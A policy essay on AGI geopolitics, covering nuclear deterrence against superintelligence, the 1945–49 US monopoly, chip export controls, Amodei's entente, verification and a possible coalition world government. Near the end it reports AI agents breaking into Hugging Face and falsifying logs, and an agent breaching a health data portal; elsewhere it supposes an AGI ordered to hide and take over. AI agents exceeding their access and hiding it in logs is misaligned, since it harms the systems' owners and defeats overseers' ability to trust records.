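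Bostrom imagines a most intensive form of surveillance in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software reviews the recordings in real time, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. He estimates that monitoring everyone in the world this way would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world economic output. He warns that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views. A world government could also become a single point of failure, since a bad faction that captured it might never allow an alternative.

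A holder's liberal values wouldn't make the inspections less intrusive, because the technology determines how much the inspectors have to see. Bostrom argues that if one person could cause a catastrophe, a country that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protected their privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters terrorists. A Western holder might therefore have to coerce other liberal states, such as Germany or India, for the same reason it would coerce China, and it would have to monitor Americans too.

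Less sweeping measures might be enough for a while. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a DNA synthesis machine. By analogy, people could rent AI from monitored providers but not own the hardware to build it. Encryption might also let inspectors check for forbidden projects without reading everything else, though it is unclear whether this could work worldwide. These measures depend on AGI continuing to need special chips.

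### Whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear retaliation

*The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear deterrent. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition fought an Iraqi army of roughly equal size, and the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

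Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists could do decades of military research in that time. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones to disable the weapons, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. If AI improves fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

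Iraq had no nuclear weapons, however. An army can miss many of its targets and still win a conventional war, but if a disarming strike misses a few nuclear weapons, the attacker could lose several cities to retaliation.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads. Suppose an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average six survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.99^600, or about 0.2%. If missile defences then stop nine out of ten survivors, each original warhead has a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting through, and the chance that none gets through rises to 55%. The attacker still has a 45% chance of losing at least one city. Real failures would come in clusters, because missing one submarine means missing every warhead aboard, and this makes complete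 success more likely but also makes any failure worse.

Submarines may be the hardest weapons to find. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) points out that physics limits how much usable information, such as engine noise, passes through churning seawater. But submarines serve for decades, and if research on undersea sensors ran 10 times faster for 10 years, it would make a century's progress within the life of a single boat. Nuclear weapons are also simple machines that nobody can hack directly because they aren't connected to networks, although the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable.

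Mobile launchers on land are easier to reach, but a state can cheaply camouflage them and add decoys. The attacker would also have to destroy all the weapons almost simultaneously, or the defender could fire those that were left. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts that even an early superintelligence would probably leave some weapons intact, potentially dozens of warheads.

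Missile defences are expensive and slow to build. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably stop a single Hwasong-18, a North Korean long-range missile, because it can't know where the launch will come from. The Trump administration estimates that its Golden Dome missile shield will take three years to build, which the essay considers generous. A rival could use those years to build more warheads or sabotage the shield. It could also get around the shield by delivering weapons by stealth bomber or torpedo, or by smuggling them in beforehand.

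A rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to act first. The forum post *Please Don't Win the AI Race* argues that American superintelligence would force China into extreme measures, and that an American victory "guarantees" America's own nuclear destruction. That claim is too strong, because China would still face devastating retaliation if it launched a nuclear attack before the United States had superintelligence. Sabotage would carry less risk of self-destruction than a nuclear attack, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on it.

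The rival could also make its weapons harder to disable. Goldstein and Salib describe states that let more people order a launch, or set their missiles to fire automatically unless someone regularly stops them. A weak state might threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil and cause a nuclear winter, which no missile shield could prevent. These measures would make an accidental nuclear war more likely. The danger could arise even if the AGI's holder did not intend to disarm anyone, because its rivals would have to plan for what it might do later.

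*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its weapons while its existing deterrent protected it. Russia has many more warheads than China but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it might eventually become too weak to resist economic and political pressure. Small nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm.

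This seems more plausible than Aschenbrenner's claim, at least while China is only months behind. He could still be right if research became extremely fast, but it would have to lead to factories and working weapons before China noticed. The AGI's holder would also have to trust an attack it could never fully rehearse.

A democracy would need a larger lead than a dictatorship before it risked a strike. In a reply below the essay, its author explains that a government that values its people's lives has to be nearly certain that no retaliation will reach them. A ruler who cares less about civilians could accept worse odds. Automation might reduce this difference, because a government that doesn't need its people's labour has less selfish reason to protect them.

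If nuclear deterrence survives, winning the AI race brings much less than world domination. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with AGI to win proxy wars (wars fought through smaller allies), since nobody would start a nuclear war to stop it. A United States that lost the race might be unable to resist Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still defend its own territory. China could also defend its own territory if the United States won.

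### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. That monopoly is the closest precedent for a Western state alone holding a decisive technology, but the US arsenal was small for most of that time. The Department of Energy's figures for the arsenal's size are lower than those in the *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* by NRDC, an American environmental group.

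| Year | Department of Energy | NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

The military may have had even fewer usable bombs than these totals. In early 1947 the stockpile probably consisted of parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled.

Few Americans knew how many atomic bombs their country had. Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control, complained in a 1949 speech that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the number was 5, 50 or 500 (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). Without that number, voters had little basis for judging how their government should use its nuclear monopoly.

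Harry Truman expected the US atomic monopoly to bring a great geopolitical advantage. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, he did not foresee how vehemently Stalin would react to the bombing of Japan, which Stalin regarded as an act against the Soviet Union. Truman's secretary of state, James Byrnes, became more willing to share control of atomic energy once he realised that the bomb wasn't helping him negotiate with Moscow.

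The most serious American proposal for international control was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that its expert advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, did not think inspections would be enough and wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium mines and do all the dangerous work itself. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that none would have a great advantage if the arrangement broke down. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

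Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, made it much harder for Moscow to accept. Under the Baruch Plan, no country could use its Security Council veto in atomic matters, and violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. The plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its secrets before the United States gave up anything important. Washington could then have abandoned the process without losing much, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto".

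The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko replied with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy them all within three months. The Security Council veto would remain, and each country would decide how to punish its own violators. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have disarmed at once in return for promises. Neither government stopped its weapons programme during the talks, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. In December the Baruch Plan received 10 votes, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

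Each plan asked the other side to become vulnerable first. The country with the monopoly wanted to keep it until it felt safe, and its rival would not accept inspection while the monopoly lasted. A holder of AGI that offered to share control might have the same problem, and might be more reluctant to give up its lead. Zaidi and Dafoe note that a state gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate, whereas AI has no obvious point where further progress stops being useful.

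### Why the United States did not strike

Some American officers wanted to attack before the Soviet Union could build an arsenal. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, traces this thinking to air-power theory, which held that nobody could reliably stop bombers once they were in the air, so the safest course was to destroy them on the ground.

In December 1947, the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended that the United States revise its "traditional attitudes" about what counts as aggression, so that it could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that President Truman should consider this. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs in the report they sent him and told him that so large a change was a political decision for him to make.

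Others were blunter, especially after the Soviet test. According to documents published by Burr (2007), General George Kenney wrote to the head of the Air Force in April 1950 that a state of war already existed, so a surprise attack would not really be preventive. That August, Secretary of the Navy Francis Matthews said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told an interviewer that he could destroy the Soviet Union's five atomic bomb sites in a week. The head of the Air Force dismissed Anderson for publicly contradicting the official policy of containing the Soviet Union.

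There is evidence that American leaders held back on principle. Truman wrote in his memoirs that war can't prevent anything "except peace". According to Gentile, the ideal of never striking first was so strong that advocates of preventive war spoke cryptically. *Containing the Atom*, a study of the official Paul Nitze, argues that key policymakers deliberately built a tradition of not using nuclear weapons, and that this took real effort because countries had usually gone on using new weapons once they had them.

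But an attack might also have failed. The Harmon Report, a 1949 military study of atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities, estimated that they would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry without breaking the public's will to fight, and might even unite the population behind its government. Soviet forces could still have overrun much of western Europe. Burr's documents show that the American bombers depended on overseas bases, mainly in Britain, and that commanders worried they did not know the locations of the main Soviet nuclear sites, which they would have needed to disarm the country.

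We can try to tell whether principle or lack of means held Americans back from preventive war by looking at what happened as their arsenal grew. By 1952 it had 841 weapons, according to the Department of Energy, and by the mid-1950s talk of preventive war had become marginal in the government. If lack of means had been the only restraint, we might expect such talk to have grown. But the Soviet ability to retaliate was growing too, so an attack was becoming more dangerous for the United States as well as more powerful.

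China in 1964 is a better test, because it was about to get its first bomb and the United States already had a vast arsenal. American officials had been discussing an attack on China's nuclear facilities since the Kennedy administration, and the CIA was planning for a possible airdrop of a team. A State Department study that Burr describes advised against both open and covert surprise attacks, because they could provoke an attack on Taiwan or draw in the Soviet Union. China tested its bomb that October. The known objections to attacking were mostly about the consequences.

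Both principle and fear of failure seem to have contributed to American restraint. We can't infer from this history how a Western holder would act if disarming a rival were easy, reliable and almost bloodless, because no American president has had that option. The record gives some reason to expect hesitation, but restraint that depends on the danger of retaliation would weaken if AI removed that danger. The end of the American nuclear monopoly also suggests that a holder who waits for a better moment may lose its lead sooner than expected. In 1944 two of Roosevelt's science advisers warned that other countries could catch up within four years, yet the first Soviet test still surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners.

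### If the holder hesitates

Leaving rivals alone is also dangerous, even if every AGI obeys its owner. If AI improves fairly gradually, the first holder would have no quick and bloodless way to stop other projects. It would have to sabotage them and then monitor the world, which could fail or start a nuclear war. Its leaders might reasonably decide not to. More governments and groups would then get AGI that could improve itself, until somebody ordered theirs to hide, build up its strength and take over.

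In this situation everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but each holder would fear that another would go first. Holders couldn't punish a cheat later, as countries that trade or negotiate year after year can, because there might be no next round. If each holder had a 1% chance per year of successfully taking over, the chance of at least one takeover within 20 years would be 63% with 5 holders, and a takeover would be practically certain with 50. The most ruthless holder would have an advantage, since it could accept destruction that the others would try to avoid.

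The claim that the first holder of AGI would find it too difficult to disarm its rivals is hard to reconcile with the claim that a later holder could easily take over. If whoever attacks first usually wins, the first holder could have attacked before it had any competitors. If it couldn't have won then, it is unclear why a later holder facing several powerful rivals could. Both claims can be true only if an attack could succeed but would be terrible. In that case, the first holder might be unwilling to attack, while a later one with fewer scruples might go ahead.

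Defence might also keep up with attack. AI could help attackers most in biology, where releasing a disease is easier than stopping it, but attackers may not have the same advantage with robots or computer networks. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and all of them know that the others might unite against an aggressor. Their record so far is encouraging, but we can't tell from it whether 50 holders would be safe, particularly if some were private groups with no territory to lose.

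If a fight would be disastrous for everyone, superhuman AI advisers should be able to predict that, and their advice might persuade a few governments to jointly stop further AGI projects. These governments would still need some force to deal with anyone who refused, but they could monitor one another as well as outsiders, so no single government would have to be trusted with all the power.

The danger of proliferation is a serious reason to limit how many people can build AGI. It is a weaker reason for one country to disarm all the others, because the same argument applies to every country that might hold AGI. Chinese leaders who accepted that argument would conclude that China should disarm the United States as soon as it could.

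### When disarming would be the coercion people fear

Disarming a rival might protect liberal institutions if a project were about to release an AI that nobody could control, or if the rival were preparing to use AI for conquest. Sabotaging the project could resemble stopping an attack in progress, if the evidence was good and the operation was unlikely to start a larger war. The AGI's holder would also have to limit the sabotage to the project and leave the other country's people and government alone. What the project is about to do should matter more than how bad the rival government is, because a democracy could also build an uncontrollable AI.

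A permanent monopoly is much harder to justify. Goldstein and Salib point out that if one nuclear power disabled every other arsenal, it could demand tribute or annex large parts of the world. A Western holder might intend neither, but disarmed countries would have to rely on the goodwill of the government that disarmed them and of every later one. Their citizens couldn't vote those governments out, and the record of American intervention gives many of them reason to worry.

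Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety rules on the rest of the world. He compares this to the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which offered countries help with peaceful nuclear technology and was ultimately backed by American military power. But that regime came at the end of the 1960s, after the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had built bombs, and it let them keep their weapons. It is a precedent for bargaining from a strong position, and perhaps for containment, but not for disarming a great power.

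He also says he values democracy because he doesn't know which values are right and wants societies to be able to compete, experiment and correct their mistakes. If one state could forbid all others from developing the most powerful technology, societies could do much less of this, and no outsider could correct that state if it went wrong.

Disarming rivals would be easier to justify if the holder accepted limits on itself. If it refused them all, Washington would be asking the world to accept the same unchecked power that the world fears Beijing would have. The holder could place its own AI under the same inspection as everyone else's, let other countries choose some of the inspectors, and agree in advance when its special powers would end. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report came closer to accepting such limits than the Baruch Plan did, because it proposed spreading nuclear plants among countries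 so that none would dominate if the arrangement collapsed.

Americans would also have reason to fear permanent inspection. It needs a large security service with access to private computers and communications, and a president who controlled that service could use it against opponents at home. The government would want to keep much of the service's work secret, so Congress might know as little about it as most Americans knew about the size of the nuclear stockpile in 1949.

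## Containing rivals or bargaining with them

The United States left the Soviet nuclear programme intact and contained Soviet power for the next four decades. A holder of AGI could treat China the same way, letting it keep its government and nuclear weapons while trying to stop it from catching up in AI or doing harm outside its borders. The holder could also offer China something in return for no longer competing.

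### What containment can stop

Chips are the easiest input to deny a rival, because only a few companies can make the best ones. A country short of chips has to train smaller models and run fewer copies of them. But cutting off the supply doesn't remove the chips the country already has, and it can't stop the country's researchers from finding methods that need fewer. It also gives the country's own chip makers a guaranteed market.

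Model weights are harder than chips to keep from a rival, and a thief who copies them has them for good, whereas a smuggled chip is out of date in a few years. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, added a control on the weights of some advanced closed models in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), but it never enforced the framework and scrapped it this November. Such a control could stop companies from transferring weights, but not spies from stealing them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei therefore wants AI companies to meet strong security standards, test their own defences by trying to break in, and work with the government against the most capable attackers.

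The holder can also strengthen its defences by fixing software flaws, protecting power grids and hospitals, and preparing for epidemics. This requires no coercion and helps against criminals and runaway AI as well as China. It works less well in biology, where Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage. Some defences also frighten rivals, since a missile shield good enough to stop retaliation would make it safer for the holder to strike first.

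Finally, the holder can watch for dangerous projects. Satellites can spot large data centres, and other countries can report what they import. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The holder can use such records to estimate a rival's computing power, but not to tell whether its researchers have found a better training method. Monitoring also won't stop a project unless someone acts on the warning.

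Even if all of this worked, the Chinese Communist Party could still use AI to repress its own citizens. Someone who wants AGI to be Western-led mainly for the sake of people in China would therefore gain little from containment.

### American chip controls in late 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. It still bars Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell, but has loosened the rules for some older chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Since 15 January 2026, they have judged each application separately.

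The exporter has to show that the sale won't delay any American order, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips. China can receive at most half as many chips of each type as American customers have received. If Americans have received 1 million H200s, Chinese customers can receive up to 500,000. Americans can also buy Blackwell chips, so the rule doesn't give China half of America's computing power.

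The rule of 16 November covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. As Stan (2026) explains in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, suppliers now need a licence to ship chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies computing power equal to more than about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

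The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company could apparently rent 700 chips in each of 150 unconnected data centres, or 105,000 in total. It would struggle to train one large model on them because the chips have to exchange data quickly during training, but it could still run many copies of a finished model.

The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion to China. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, so they can install chips in Brazil that a Brazilian company would need Washington's permission to buy. The Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Even mild containment of China therefore involves coercing countries that are not America's rivals.

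Enforcement has been uneven. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four government agencies wanted to put the company on a trade blacklist but the Commerce Department had not done so, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*. Megaspeed says it obeys the law.

Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies trained their latest models on Blackwell chips. Even if he is right, the companies might have rented the chips abroad rather than smuggled them.

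China has also turned down chips it could have bought. Bessent describes a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200 and attributes it to China's efforts to build its own chips, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He has an interest in making the sales policy look harmless, but his explanation fits Beijing's long-standing support for its chip industry.

These refusals make it harder to measure what the controls have achieved. America's roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power is also due to the much higher revenue of its AI companies. Amodei says the controls have contributed greatly to America's overall lead. He has an interest in the controls because his company competes with Chinese laboratories, but the delays at Zhipu and Moonshot suggest that losing access to American chips does hurt Chinese developers.

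IFP's forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much further the new rule could set China back. Before the rule, IFP expected nearly a third of China's advanced computing power at the end of 2027 to come from renting overseas and another 7% from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Together that is about 40%. IFP also thinks a 16-fold advantage in chips is worth about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so halving China's computing power would set it back a little over 3 months, and losing 40% would set it back 2 to 3 months.

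That estimate assumes that Washington closes both routes completely and that China can't replace the chips. An extra 2 or 3 months would matter much more if AI research were already running 10 times faster.

China can deny supplies too, so Washington can tighten its own controls only as far as it can bear the retaliation. China makes 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips, and its limits on mineral exports helped force Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the November rule. A week later it extended a suspension of its controls on gallium and several other materials until 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch".

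### The entente strategy

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* combines containment with an offer to other countries. Under his "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI, even if only temporarily, by building quickly, securing its chip supply and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use the lead to achieve military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support for its efforts to promote democracy.

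The coalition's remaining opponents would become isolated. Eventually they would do better to give up the contest and take the benefits than to keep competing against a stronger coalition. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology.

By June 2026 he had a more detailed plan. Members would trade chips and chip-making machines freely, agree on compatible safety tests, and help one another approve new medicines developed with the help of AI. They would defend each other with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences, and coordinate support for people who lose their jobs to AI.

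Amodei would start the coalition with democracies, then admit other countries that met its standards. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. If some governments stay out, he wants the coalition to make the disadvantages of doing so clear and to "contain and outcompete" those committed to repression.

Members of the coalition Amodei describes would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those he proposes for the United States. He also says each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, which is hard to reconcile with that condition. The United States, which would be the most powerful member, does not yet meet the condition because its agencies can still buy Americans' data in bulk, a practice Amodei wants the law to stop. If the coalition applied its standards strictly, the United States would have to change its laws before joining.

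The physicist Max Tegmark objects that racing for the necessary lead could leave nobody in control of the AI. If the democracies could get the lead safely, whether their offer was coercive would depend on its terms and on what happened to countries that refused.

### When an offer becomes an ultimatum

Philosophers often follow Robert Nozick, who argued in a 1969 essay on coercion that whether a proposal is an offer or a threat depends on what would have happened without it. An offer gives the other party an extra option and leaves it no worse off if it refuses, while a threat makes refusing worse than being left alone.

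Suppose China would get 10 units of benefit if the coalition left it alone. If it gets 14 by joining and still gets 10 by refusing, it has received an offer. Now suppose the coalition cuts China off, so that refusing brings only 4, and then offers it 8 to join. China does better by accepting than by refusing, but it ends up worse off than if the coalition had never acted, so this is an ultimatum even if the coalition calls the extra 4 units a benefit.

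People can reasonably disagree about what leaving China alone would mean. American companies don't owe China their best chips, so refusing to sell them may only be withholding a favour. Pressing Malaysia or Brazil not to supply China goes further, because it interferes with trade between other countries. Sabotaging Chinese factories would clearly be coercion. The more the coalition blocks what China could get or build without its help, the closer its offer comes to an ultimatum.

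If Amodei is right about the stakes, countries are less likely to have a free choice about joining the coalition. He thinks a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. A country that weak would have to join on any terms, unless it trusted the coalition to leave it alone.

Under the 2024 strategy, the coalition would ask countries to support the promotion of democracy, which could lead China's leaders to lose their power and perhaps their freedom. They wouldn't see better medicines for Chinese citizens as making up for that. They would find it easier to accept a ban on a few dangerous kinds of AI, with the same inspections for the coalition as for China. The coalition's treatment of a country that declines to join but threatens nobody would be one sign of its intentions. If that country can still trade and feel safe, the offer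 was probably genuine.

### Contain and verify

*Contain and verify*, by the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, argues that the United States might have to stop China from ever building certain kinds of AI, such as one that can disrupt nuclear command systems. A Chinese AI that could do this even a small percentage of the time would endanger the United States, and a more reliable American one would not remove that danger. China has the same reason to fear an American AI, so each country has an interest in keeping the other below certain levels of capability.

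China would also have to stop in a way the United States could verify, which Adler calls "verifiably yielding". Otherwise, China might catch up in secret or lose control of an AI it was rushing to build. Adler thinks researchers have neglected methods for confirming that a country is not developing AGI. He wants investment in these methods now because they could also help the two countries avoid a race.

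Inspectors would have to account for advanced chips, look for undeclared data centres and check that the declared ones were not training forbidden models. If China had 1 million advanced chips and inspectors could account for 98% of them, the missing 20,000 would be too few for a project that needed 100,000. But if better methods halved the number needed every year, the same project would need only 12,500 chips after three years, and the missing ones would be enough. A treaty would therefore have to keep tightening its limits or restrict research into more efficient training.

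The choice of inspectors depends on which countries accept limits. If only China had to stop work on AGI, American inspectors could check compliance, but China would have to open its most sensitive sites to a rival that accepted no inspection itself. The Soviet Union rejected a similar arrangement in 1946. Under a mutual limit, each country could inspect the other, or both could rely on an international agency. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other country.

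That treaty also shows how slowly states can respond to cheating. In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of breaking it, but did not withdraw until 2019. Under an AI agreement, states might have to respond within weeks. Suppose a forbidden training run takes four months. If inspectors need two months to notice it and governments argue for another month about what it means, only one month remains to stop it.

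The response could begin with an immediate inspection, then move to cutting off shared chips and models. If China still refused to stop, the United States could resume its own project or resort to sabotage. Resuming would restart the race, and sabotage would bring back the dangers of disarming. Both countries would need to agree on these steps beforehand, because neither would trust the other to invent penalties during a crisis. A good agreement would also catch cheating early enough for the milder penalties to work.

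### A coalition that might become a world government

The members of a successful coalition might end up governing everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which its author describes as work in progress, explains how this could happen without anyone planning it. By default, the project's governing board would have the final say over which instructions the first AGI follows, including any changes to them. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board would have an overwhelming advantage. It might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers and stop them from developing superintelligence. The board alone would decide whether to give up this advantage.

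Forethought thinks this is least likely if a private company builds AGI, because the company's government can take control of it. A government project faces weaker limits, though other countries might threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts until it shared its models. A coalition would be harder to pressure because it could have more military power and control the whole supply chain. Forethought still prefers a coalition, since its members could resist if one of their governments became authoritarian.

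Forethought wants democracies to govern the project, partly because it doesn't expect the United States to accept a global vote. It also argues that the largest gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding rule by one person. Going from one person to 100 million increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, whereas going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion increases it only about tenfold.

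This argument relies on counting people in multiples, and the last multiple contains most of humanity. It also treats the number of people as a measure of diversity, although voters in a few rich countries may share many moral blind spots. Forethought's point about feasibility is stronger. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. That suggests a global vote could be less liberal, though 31% is also worrying.

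Forethought wants each country in the coalition to have a fixed share of the votes. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. Equal votes per country would give citizens of the smallest countries far more influence than Americans, so the United States would probably refuse.

Suppose the United States had 50% of the votes and five allies had 10% each. If decisions needed more than half the votes, the United States could pass anything with the support of one ally and block any decision alone. If decisions needed two-thirds, it would need two allies, so a president who wanted to misuse the project would have to win over two foreign governments.

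Those votes would matter only if they controlled what the machines did. A president whose soldiers guarded all the data centres could ignore a vote. The coalition would be safer if its data centres were in several countries and no government could run the most powerful AI alone.

Forethought also wants these arrangements to expire after a fixed period, so that people can design permanent ones with more time and AGI's help. Its model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began in 1964 under interim rules that gave the American partner most of the votes. Intelsat's members replaced those rules with permanent ones in 1973. The precedent is encouraging because the leading country gave up its majority, but the other members could have built their own satellites if the Americans had refused. A coalition with a decisive lead would face no such pressure to share power when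 its interim period ended.

### Whether outsiders could trust the coalition

Countries that expected someone else to become the world government might steal the AGI's weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack. Forethought therefore wants the coalition to give outsiders major benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty. Forethought does not explain how to make these assurances credible.

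Sharing the benefits is the easier part. If AGI raised the coalition's annual income from $60 trillion to $600 trillion, giving outsiders 5% of the increase would provide them with $27 trillion a year, close to what the United States produces today. The coalition would keep the other 95%.

But the coalition could stop sending money. Outsiders would depend less on its goodwill if it gave them things it couldn't easily take back, such as the formula for a medicine, defensive software or a data centre on their own territory. Access to a model on the coalition's servers would be a much weaker guarantee, because the coalition could switch it off. Copies of the most powerful models would be the strongest guarantee, but handing them over would end the coalition's lead.

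A promise to respect sovereignty is harder to believe because AGI could remove the selfish reasons for keeping it. Suppose a coalition could gain 10 units by seizing a weaker country's resources. Today it might lose 30 through war, reduced trade and angry allies, so it has a selfish reason to keep its word. If AGI let it win without casualties and make everything it needed at home, the loss might fall to 3. Outsiders would then have to rely on the conscience of the coalition's current and future governments.

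Past promises are a poor guide to what a state will do once it has that much power, but they show why outsiders might not trust new ones. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain signed assurances about its borders in 1994. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Trump's threat to take Greenland from a treaty ally gives outsiders further reason to doubt such promises.

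The coalition could train its AGI to refuse any order to attack a country that kept its side of the bargain, and let outsiders test the model. Those outsiders would also have to confirm that the tested model was the one in use and that the next one would have the same limits. Nobody yet has a reliable way to do this, and the tests might not detect a hidden loyalty.

Outsiders would be safer if they could still punish the coalition for breaking a promise. A country might keep its nuclear deterrent, or control a part the coalition needed for its chips. Leaving outsiders this leverage could make the coalition's assurances much more credible, but the coalition would have to accept that it couldn't dominate everyone. The best time to agree on these limits is before anyone has a decisive lead, while outsiders can still refuse.

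### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have so far talked mainly about preventing accidents and misuse. In 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Bessent said one purpose was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

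When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that they planned the next round of talks for November.

Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the United States had attacked China. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on which incidents to share, and probably assign technical staff to the job.

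Reporting an incident could reveal how capable a model is or how poorly a company protects it, so each government would be tempted to stay silent. Triolo thinks the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suspects that September's limited results are about the most current relations allow, partly because China is close enough behind America in AI to believe it can catch up. He still thinks talking could build some confidence.

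Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that they announced no major breakthrough but, according to the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI. Their unwritten understanding would stop AI from taking "major military actions" on its own. Bessent's description doesn't specify which actions are major or how much a person has to do, so an officer approving a thousand targets in a minute might count as human involvement.

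None of this limits how powerful either country's AI can become, and nothing announced so far would let one side inspect the other's laboratories. But the dialogue continued despite a new round of containment. The United States issued its chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Xi still met Trump, and they expect to meet again in Miami in December.

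### Comparing the three approaches

| | Containment | Bargaining | Disarming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion needed | Trade controls, spying and pressure on third countries | Little if refusing is safe, much more if it brings punishment | Force, sabotage or compelled surrender, then intrusive inspection |
| How easily the holder could reverse it | Fairly easily, though the rival may no longer want its chips | Easily at first, but it can't take back shared weights or secrets | Hardly at all after an attack |
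| Likely failure | The rival builds its own chips, steals weights or finds cheaper methods | The two sides never agree, or one cheats | Some weapons survive and the rival retaliates |

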